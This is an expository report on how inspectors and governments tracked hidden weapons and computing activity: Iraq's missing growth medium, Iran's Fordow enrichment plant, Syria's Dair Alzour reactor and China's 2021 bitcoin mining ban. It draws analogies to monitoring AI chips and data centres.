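With these powers, UNSCOM could see that Al Hakam was making poor-quality animal feed in the early 1990s. UNSCOM needed another kind of evidence to establish what the plant had done in 1989 and 1990.

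### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological work. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried as part of this review to draw up a "material balance" of equipment and growth medium, in which the amount that came in should equal the amount used, destroyed or still in store. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. A weapons plant needs tonnes of it, far more than hospitals need to identify infections.

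Former suppliers told UNSCOM what they had sold to Iraq. Iraq acknowledged that its Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the division had bought it for hospitals on behalf of the health ministry and had ordered too much by mistake.

UNSCOM compared the purchase with plausible demand. By Iraq's own declarations, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in store, and the subtraction runs as follows:

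| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | 39 |
| Found in store | 22 |
| Missing | 17 |
| The most that hospitals would have used in five years | 1 |
| Missing after that allowance | 16 |

The one-tonne allowance is generous, because the health ministry went on buying its own medium in the usual small quantities. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the import agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same types. Iraq's figures were imprecise and kept changing, but even if hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq declared, they would have consumed ten tonnes in five years, and seven would still have been missing.

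The packaging and the types of medium also suggested that it was not meant for hospitals. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq had not ordered the types that hospitals use most, and had ordered types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

Iraq replied that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. It said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the looted hospitals, though tonnes of good medium remained in store. Iraq produced documents showing deliveries to the health ministry, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

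The exact amount missing is uncertain. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, a later account on a disarmament website, gives 20 tonnes instead of 17. The difference may come from purchases in 1989 and 1990, which UNSCOM also knew about. It does not affect UNSCOM's April 1995 conclusion that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the material to produce agents for weapons. That careful claim about Iraq's past activity was correct.

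### Admission, defection and demolition

Iraq had been holding back information about its biological programme to bargain with. UNSCOM (1995) reported in June that Iraq had offered to resolve the biological questions, but only once the inspectors had closed all the other files. On 1 July, apparently encouraged by parts of that report, Iraqi officials admitted in a brief oral presentation that they had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting any into weapons. The accounting had left Iraq with no credible story, but it probably timed its confession in the hope of getting the embargo lifted.

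UNSCOM's October 1995 *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* describes Iraq's written declaration, which arrived on 4 August and gave figures for production and for the consumption of growth medium. The inspectors strongly suspected that officials had adjusted both figures to account for the missing tonnes. UNSCOM had published the size of the gap in April, so anyone writing a false account would have known how much medium it had to explain.

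On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. It blamed Hussein Kamel for the concealment. On 20 August UNSCOM collected a large cache of documents from his chicken farm. The defection exposed the weapons, but Iraq had admitted the purpose of Al Hakam more than a month before he left.

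Iraq now declared that all its sites together had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. It said it had secretly destroyed the weapons and the remaining agent in the summer of 1991, and had kept Al Hakam by disguising it.

UNSCOM told Iraq in December 1995 to stop all work at the plant. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had asked UNSCOM to put off any destruction for as long as possible. In mid-1996 Iraq demolished the whole complex and more than 300 pieces of equipment under UNSCOM's supervision. It also destroyed some 28 tonnes of growth medium and chemical ingredients from Al Hakam and four other storage sites. UNSCOM was more lenient with a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al-Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin, because the plant had been built for a real civilian purpose. The inspectors had about 40 pieces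 of equipment destroyed and disabled the air-handling system, but left the buildings standing.

### Inspectors and spies

After 1995 UNSCOM trusted Iraqi declarations much less. It searched for documents and for the organisations that hid them, which took its teams into security and military premises. In July 1998 an inspector found a paper on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from the team. The paper's figures showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, according to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), so more bombs might have been left in 1991.

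Iraq complained that Americans dominated UNSCOM, spied for Washington and would never let the sanctions end. In late October 1997 it gave the American inspectors a week to leave, and on 13 November it expelled them. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, then withdrew most of the other inspectors, because the United Nations would not let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality. All the inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week later, after Russia mediated.

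Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring at the end of October. It agreed to cooperate again in mid-November under threat of bombing, but on 15 December Butler reported that it had not kept its promises. He withdrew his staff the next day, on American advice, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Iraq therefore did not expel the inspectors in 1998, although people often say it did, but it refused to let them back until 2002.

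The complaint about spying had a real basis. UNSCOM had hardly any resources of its own. Its *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) estimated that member states had met about two thirds of its costs in kind, by lending experts, aircraft, cameras and communications equipment. The lenders included intelligence services with their own interest in Iraq.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had exploited this arrangement. In the most serious account, Barton Gellman of The Washington Post cited American officials and documents and wrote that US agencies had hidden listening equipment in the radio relays that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons, and nobody had told UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM also ran its own eavesdropping operation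 to learn how Iraq hid things. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, said that Washington took over that operation and shared little of what it heard.

Butler replied that UNSCOM had accepted help from governments only for disarmament. UNSCOM's defenders argued that inspectors facing organised concealment needed intelligence that only governments could supply. That is a good defence of UNSCOM's own eavesdropping, but it does not justify equipment that another government hid in UNSCOM's relays for its own purposes. Iraq was hiding documents and lying about its weapons long before the reported surveillance began, so the spying cannot explain its early obstruction. The spying also does not weaken the case against Al Hakam, which was based on sales records and Iraq's own figures.

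The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999 and had the new body employ its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, as UNSCOM had.

### When "unaccounted for" became "hidden"

A material balance produces a remainder, and several things can make it up:

missing material = unrecorded use + losses and errors + unrecorded destruction + hidden stock

Inspectors could tell from the 17 tonnes of missing growth medium that Iraq had not used its supply as it claimed. They could not tell whether any of the medium, or anything Iraq had grown in it, still existed. The same calculation applies when a country's recorded imports of AI chips exceed the capacity anyone can find in its data centres.

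Before the 2003 invasion many people assumed that Iraq still had everything it could not account for. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that Iraq had not accounted for enough material to produce over 25,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq had declared 8,500 litres. The larger figure was an estimate of what Iraq could have made, so much of the unaccounted-for anthrax may never have existed. In March the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament it was "palpably absurd" to suppose that Saddam Hussein had unilaterally destroyed his weapons.

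The suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had lied for years, and it had used claims of destruction to deceive inspectors. In 1992 it said it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but UNSCOM concluded in 1995 that the true number was 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making missile engines. Physical evidence also suggested that Iraq had kept some biological warheads after July 1991, when it claimed to have destroyed them all. UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that failure to resolve the main gaps would point to "more ominous explanations" for the others.

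Resolution 687 encouraged the same reading by putting the burden of proof on Iraq. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM reasonably refused, because Iraq controlled the evidence. But a government may be unable to prove it has disarmed because it destroyed the proof, so its failure can breach the resolution without being evidence of a stockpile.

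In 1991 Iraq decided to admit only to research, so it destroyed its biological weapons in secret and removed the records. Officials later said that the order had been oral, and none could recall its exact date. When Iraq finally wanted people to believe its account, it had little evidence to offer. Inspectors found anthrax spores where Iraq said it had dumped the agent at Al Hakam, and bomb remains at a firing range. These finds confirmed that Iraq had destroyed some weapons, but nobody could work out from the contaminated soil how many litres of agent it had dumped.

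Missiles were much easier to account for than growth medium. Iraq had imported 819 from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM the engines' serial numbers. Records and supervised destruction accounted for 734. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the other 85, and inspectors dug up engine remains from 83 of them, leaving two unaccounted for. Growth medium has no serial numbers, and bacteria consume it. Even if Iraq had become fully honest, inspectors could probably never have accounted for its biological materials as completely.

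In February 2003, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that missing chemical weapons existed, but he did not rule it out. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March, two weeks before the invasion, reported that more than three months of renewed inspections had found no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998. The searches were incomplete, and small mobile or underground plants would have been hard to find. Even so, each tip that led inspectors to an empty site should have made a hidden stock seem less likely, although the amount unaccounted for did not change.

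The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that later searched the country, suspected that Iraq hoped to resume biological work one day, but it found no direct evidence that Iraq had produced anthrax with the growth medium it made itself in the 1990s. In its final history, UNMOVIC concluded that neither its own inspectors nor the Survey Group had found anything to contradict Iraq's claim that it destroyed its biological weapons and bulk agent in 1991.

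## The underground enrichment plant at Fordow, 2009 to 2026

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran secretly built inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France exposed it publicly. IAEA inspectors visited it for more than fifteen years, until Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They have not been back, and the IAEA can no longer say where Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium. In Syria, by contrast, Israel bombed an undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour in 2007, before any inspector had seen it, and the IAEA could not settle its main questions about the site until 2026.

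### Reactor fuel and weapons material

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects well over a hundred of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

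Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce either, because the operator can feed enriched gas back in and enrich it again. The last part of the work is also much shorter than one might expect from the percentages. If a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, seven of them U-235, and keeps all seven, it must remove 860 of the others to reach 5 per cent, another 128 to reach 60 per cent, and only four more to reach 90 per cent.

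### Too small for a power station

After its first visit, the IAEA described the plant in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran was building it to hold sixteen cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total. Iran planned to install only the IR-1, its oldest type, but said it could later adapt the halls for more advanced machines. Outside estimates put the halls under at least 80 metres of rock.

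President Barack Obama announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh on 25 September 2009, with the British and French leaders beside him, and said the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. American officials told reporters that 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb or two a year.

Iran's production figures support the claim about power stations. Its larger plant, at Natanz, produced 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in just under a year and was running 3,936 centrifuges by the end. At a similar rate, 3,000 machines would yield roughly half a tonne of enriched uranium a year. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, so Fordow would have needed about 40 years to make one year's fuel. The claim about bombs is plausible too, at least if Iran fed Fordow with uranium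 already enriched at Natanz.

Iran replied that Fordow was a reserve plant, meant to keep enrichment going if Natanz was attacked. It told the IAEA that other countries were threatening to bomb Natanz, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for one of the protected sites that Iran was preparing for various agencies. The threat was real, as the bombing of Natanz in 2025 showed. Iran's account explains Fordow's depth and secrecy, but it explains the size less well, because a reserve plant too small to fuel a power reactor preserves little beyond the ability to enrich. New Paradigms Forum's critical post *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* accused the IAEA of credulity for adopting Iran's name for the site, the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant, in a report. That was unfair, because the IAEA said in the same report that its inspectors still had questions about the plant's purpose.

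### When to reveal what the spies knew

American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching the site for several years. Commercial satellite images that the IAEA obtained show construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images could show digging but not what Iran planned to put in the tunnels. Several governments also gave the IAEA extensive details of the plant's internal design, which must have come from documents, intercepted messages or people.

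Governments had good reasons to wait before accusing Iran. In 2006 Fordow was a set of tunnels. Iran could have called it a shelter, and by Iran's own account the site had begun as something similar. An early accusation would also have put the sources at risk and given Iran time to move the project elsewhere. But waiting meant that the IAEA planned its inspections without knowing about the plant. It also meant relying on the intelligence services to notice that Iran was about to bring in uranium.

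The three governments may not have chosen the moment freely. American officials believed Iran wrote to the IAEA because it had learned its secret was out. In the letter, Iran said it had decided to build a new pilot plant for enrichment up to 5 per cent, and that construction was under way.

Inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009. Iran let them into every area, and they took photographs and swabs. They found pipes, cables and the mountings for centrifuges, but no centrifuges. The layout matched both Iran's design information and the details other governments had supplied. The timing of the exposure was therefore useful, because the plant was recognisable but still far from operating.

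The IAEA wrote that Iran's disclosure of Fordow left it less confident that Iran was building no other secret plants. It asked to interview Fordow's project manager and see the original drawings. Iran answered that it had no other undeclared facilities under construction or in operation.

### Two versions of the reporting rule

Whether Iran's letter was late depended on which version of a rule called Code 3.1 applied. The rule belongs to the technical arrangements attached to Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. A later report, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), sets out both versions. They give very different deadlines for Fordow, which Iran said it planned to start operating in 2011:

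| Version of Code 3.1 | When a state must report a new facility | Deadline for Fordow | Iran's letter of September 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normally at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | Around mid-2010 | Some nine months early |
| Modified, which Iran accepted in 2003 | As soon as it decides to build or authorises building, whichever is earlier | Second half of 2007, on Iran's dates | About two years late |

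In March 2007 Iran stopped applying the modified version and said it had gone back to the original because its parliament had never ratified the change. Iran presented the 2009 letter as voluntary cooperation. The IAEA held that the modified version remained in force, and it had the better argument. Under the safeguards agreement, the two sides can change these arrangements if both agree, and the IAEA had not agreed to go back.

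Iran's argument also depended on when it had decided to build the plant. Other governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006. If Iran made the decision that year, it broke the modified rule while still accepting that rule, and its change of position in 2007 would not excuse the breach. The drawings that inspectors requested might have shown when Iran made the decision.

The original rule gave inspectors time to prepare before uranium arrived, but it also allowed a state to legally keep a nearly finished plant secret. An agreement on AI would likewise have to specify whether governments must report a data centre when they decide to build it or only shortly before the chips arrive.

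### Inspections, sanctions and the 2015 agreement

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors censured Iran on 27 November 2009 and urged it to stop building the plant. Iran's envoy said the resolution would end the cooperation Iran had offered beyond its obligations, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The UN Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010, and the United States and the European Union later restricted Iran's oil sales and banks.

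Iran finished the plant anyway. By November 2012 it had installed 2,784 centrifuges, the most the halls could hold, and was using 696 of them to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. Iran had a civilian reason to enrich to that level, which was to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, but in 2009 it had declared Fordow as a plant for enriching to 5 per cent. Inspectors could report each change but had no power to prevent it.

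The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers stopped enrichment at Fordow for a time. Iran promised to turn the plant into a research centre and keep all uranium out of it for 15 years. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, some idle and some making isotopes for other purposes. Elsewhere in the country it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

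President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow again in November 2019. In February 2021 it ended the wider access that the agreement had given inspectors and again stopped applying the modified Code 3.1. By late 2022 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow.

Inspectors who arrived unannounced in January 2023 found that Iran had connected two of the plant's cascades in a way it had not declared. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran said these came from unintended fluctuations, which may have been true. The inspectors would not have known about the connection or the particles without access to the cascades and the right to take samples.

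### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities at locations other than Fordow. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, dropping twelve of its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated that the damage would delay Iran's programme by a few months, in an assessment that leaked within days. The Pentagon soon spoke of one to two years. Iranian officials later said that enrichment had stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in late October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle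 Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The estimate of a few months was therefore much too low for Fordow. The threat of more bombing may have done as much as the damage to keep Iran from rebuilding.

The IAEA estimates that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments still believed that most of it was intact. *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, cites diplomats as saying that much of the most highly enriched uranium had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which appeared to have escaped destruction.

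### Seventeen months without access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran then admitted inspectors to several undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The UN sanctions came back into force in late September, under a procedure that France, Germany and Britain had started in August. In November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

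The IAEA had to rely on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. According to Newsday, the agency also saw activity at Fordow and Natanz but could not tell its purpose without a visit. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. La Nouvelle Tribune lists Fordow among the nuclear sites they hit in the new war. That claim is doubtful because the IAEA's June report describes damage in 2026 at Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab but mentions none at Fordow.

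Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 that provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. This account comes from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

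By mid-November inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power station several times that year, but none of the bombed sites. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Tabnak fairly pointed out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any. Many governments made that mistake with Iraq, treating anthrax it could not account for as proof that it still had some.

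On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access until the war had ended for good and the other side had met Iran's conditions. He also suspected that the IAEA wanted to visit to judge how well American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence of such a motive, but the worry is not absurd, because a tour of Fordow's halls would show what the bombs had done, and the IAEA reports to a board on which the United States sits.

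Western governments reject the argument that the attacks excuse Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections and that Iran could not suspend its obligations. They are probably right about the law. But only Iran can now show them the size and location of the stockpile, two of their main concerns, and it has little reason to do so while the United States threatens to bomb again.

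### Dair Alzour

Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive the allegation that it had been a reactor until April 2008, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). By then Syria had levelled the site. If Israel or the United States had told the IAEA before the bombing, inspectors could have asked to see the building while it stood. Syria might have hurried to load the fuel, or refused, but a refusal would itself have been evidence.

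Syria allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs. The IAEA also learned that Syria had bought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite. Graphite can slow the neutrons in a reactor, and barite makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the purchases were for civilian, non-nuclear purposes. IAEA (2010) judged only that the items could also have supported the construction of a reactor.

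In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not say what three other suspect locations had been used for (IAEA, 2012). The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations, but Syria still did not answer the agency's questions.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and in July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store. Grossi said inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reported that excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor.

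The IAEA could now establish that the reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, and that Syria had made the fuel domestically. It also said that, of the three other locations, one was for converting uranium or making fuel, one held construction material, and one was for storage and planned reprocessing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient at making material for weapons, but added that nobody could judge Syria's intentions.

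Some of the history is still unknown. Britain's representative said in *Syria* (Farrey, 2026) that Britain wants to know where the uranium came from. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الوكالة الذرية»: مفاعل دير الزور كان شبه مكتمل ويمكن استخدامه لإنتاج أسلحة*, Grossi had no mandate to investigate the alleged North Korean role, and he did not rule out that Assad's officials had set off explosions at the site to hinder investigators. Inspectors got to the evidence only after a change of government, and the board closed the case on 9 September 2026.

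### Delay and knowledge

The attack on Dair Alzour did far more to stop a weapons programme than the attack on Fordow seems to have done. The Syrian reactor needed only its fuel, and Syria never built another. The fuel, 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, survived, but it was much less dangerous without the reactor, because natural uranium metal is no use in a bomb unless someone first irradiates it in a reactor and extracts the plutonium.

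The bombing in June 2025 stopped Iran's known enrichment plants but probably spared most of the enriched uranium they had produced over the years. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had nearly all the enrichment needed for a weapon, and the rest could be done in a hall much smaller than Fordow. Inspectors had not seen the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many centrifuges it has left.

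Inspectors lost correspondingly more knowledge in Iran. Before the attacks, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to PBS, but by December 2026 it had not done so for almost a year and a half. The war also prevented an inspection of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and still does not know exactly where the plant is.

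Defenders of the strikes can answer that inspectors had watched Iran raise its enrichment level from 5 to 60 per cent without being able to stop it, and that good information about a growing stockpile is of little use if nobody acts on it. Iran had also been reducing inspectors' access for four years before the strikes, so the IAEA's information was already incomplete. These points justify some action in 2025, but bombing and watching were never the only options. The 2015 agreement had kept uranium out of Fordow for almost four years with inspectors present, and the United States was the party that left it.

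The value of the bargain depends largely on whether the dangerous part of a programme can be moved. The Syrian reactor could not be moved, but a few vehicles could carry all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. AI chips are also portable, which is a problem for proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage.

An attack also affects where a government builds next. Iran has been digging under a peak near Natanz known as Pickaxe Mountain. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. The work began before the strikes, but they gave Iran a strong reason to continue. The site could hold centrifuges or a factory for making them, but the IAEA has never inspected it. On 26 November 2026 Trump said the United States would "absolutely hit" the mountain in any further attack, but had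 seen no real activity there, as Khaama Press reported in *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain*. Inspectors visited Fordow within five weeks of learning that it existed in 2009, whereas Washington may have to rely on satellite images and its own intelligence alone to decide whether to bomb Pickaxe Mountain.

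## Bitcoin mines driven out of China and away from a US missile base

In April 2021 miners in China did about 46 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining. The government banned it that spring, and by July the best available data showed no mining left in the country. By September the same data put China back at 22 per cent, because many miners had carried on in secret, as some still do. Others took their machines abroad, many to the United States. In May 2024 President Joe Biden ordered a company owned mostly by Chinese nationals to give up a mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of a nuclear missile base.

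### What a mine has in common with an AI data centre

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a batch of transactions to the shared ledger and receives new bitcoins as payment. To win, the miner's machines try one number after another in a fixed formula until a result falls below a set threshold. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's chances depend on how many guesses its machines make per second, called the hashrate. In mid-2026 the whole network's hashrate was about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 940 billion billion guesses per second.

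A large mine is therefore a building packed with chips that run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Like an AI data centre, it needs a strong power connection and a lot of cooling. According to Frances's article *Bitcoin News Today*, which is based on figures from the investment firm CoinShares, the American mining company Marathon has set up mines in containers of roughly 10 megawatts each. Ten megawatts is about enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents.

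Bitcoin mines and AI data centers are similar enough that one can replace the other. Philpot (2026) reported in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing. These companies are selling their land and grid connections more than their machines, because a mining chip can calculate only one formula and can't train a model. A miner that wants AI customers has to install different chips, and usually better cooling and networks too.

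Mines are also much easier to scatter. Each machine guesses independently and exchanges very little data, so a miner can put 20 machines in a house and 20 more across town with almost no loss of performance. Chips that train one AI model together, by contrast, must exchange data constantly over fast links. A mine can also shut down whenever electricity runs short, while most AI customers expect nearly continuous service.

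AI infrastructure also costs more than mining infrastructure. Frances puts it at $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with $700,000 to $1 million for mining. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, while a single advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands. If police seize a roomful of mining machines, the owner may be able to replace them with a few months' profits. Because of these differences, hiding AI chips is probably harder than the history of illegal mining suggests. That history is still the best available evidence of what happens when a government orders a whole computing industry off its territory.

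### The orders of 2021

Inner Mongolia, a coal region in northern China, acted first. It had energy targets to meet and announced on 9 March 2021 that it would close its cryptocurrency mines, according to China Services Info's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations*, which added that mining had nothing to do with the real economy. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, pledged for the first time to crack down on bitcoin mining. Qinghai ordered its mines to shut, and Xinjiang told miners in one industrial hub to do the same. In Sichuan, then the second-largest mining province, the authorities cut power to every mine at midnight on 20 June. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) attributes the campaign mainly to fear of financial speculation, with the environment as a second reason.

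Cutting the power works only on mines that officials know about. To find the rest, Inner Mongolia set up a telephone hotline, an email address and an office to take reports, according to Forkast.News' *Illegal crypto mining in Inner Mongolia crosshairs as reporting hotline set up*. The region wanted tips about miners, their landlords, companies that obtained electricity illegally, and mines that posed as data centres. Caixin Global's *China Hits Cryptocurrencies With Double Whammy* (2021) explains that this disguise was attractive because data centres qualified for favourable taxes, land and electricity prices. Officials would already have known that these buildings existed, who ran them and that they were full of computers, but they could learn what the computers did only by going inside or hearing from someone who had.

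Yunnan, a province with plenty of hydropower, looked at how miners got their electricity. Some bought it directly from power stations, which was cheaper because it avoided the state grid's fees. In June the province acted against these private connections. Fortune (2021) suggested that the measure could become a ban in practice, since it raised miners' costs and would let the authorities cut off their power later. The measure would also have put a grid meter on each mine, which would have recorded its electricity use.

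### Measuring an industry that has gone into hiding

In *Geographic shift*, a University of Cambridge release, Rauchs (2021) reported that declared mining in mainland China fell to effectively zero in July and August 2021, from a high of 75.5 per cent of the world total in September 2019. Rauchs had found in an earlier release that China was losing share well before the ban, and was down to 46 per cent by April 2021. The next release, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), recorded the recovery. The later figures below come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the American mining-services company Luxor, the first of them from its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025).

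| Period | China's share of world mining | Capacity in China (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | not given | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | not given | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Rauchs |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 | Hashrate Index |
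| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | about 115 | Philpot |

The Cambridge shares depend on data from mining pools. A small miner working alone might wait years for a win, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the rewards. Every machine connects to its pool over the internet, so the pool can estimate the machine's location from the address of the connection. Four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) gave Cambridge their totals by country.

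Those four pools had only about 37 per cent of the network's computing power when the project began publishing locations, and the other miners may have been distributed differently. Three of the four had Chinese roots, so the sample probably overrepresented Chinese miners before the ban. The larger problem is that miners can route their connections through other countries. Cambridge's figures placed more than 9 per cent of world mining in Ireland and Germany combined in August 2021, although its researchers knew of hardly any mines in either. They think the error is usually moderate, because a long detour delays a miner's answers and can cost it rewards. A sudden ban gives miners more reason to accept that delay.

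The network's total hashrate is much more reliable. Anyone can calculate it from how difficult the guessing is and how quickly miners succeed, and false addresses don't affect it. It fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, so machines making up more than a third of the network had really stopped. China was the only place where that many could have stopped at once, which means the ban worked, at least for a month or two.

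But the zero was almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's figures imply that the whole network grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's reported capacity jumped from nothing to more than 30. Unless miners in other countries switched off on a large scale that month, roughly half of the new Chinese capacity was already running in August but counted under other countries. Cambridge also concluded that many miners had kept working behind foreign connections, because it thought nobody could have found or built enough hidden premises in a month. It believed they grew less cautious once the first shock had passed, and named off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as two of the main ways they had stayed hidden.

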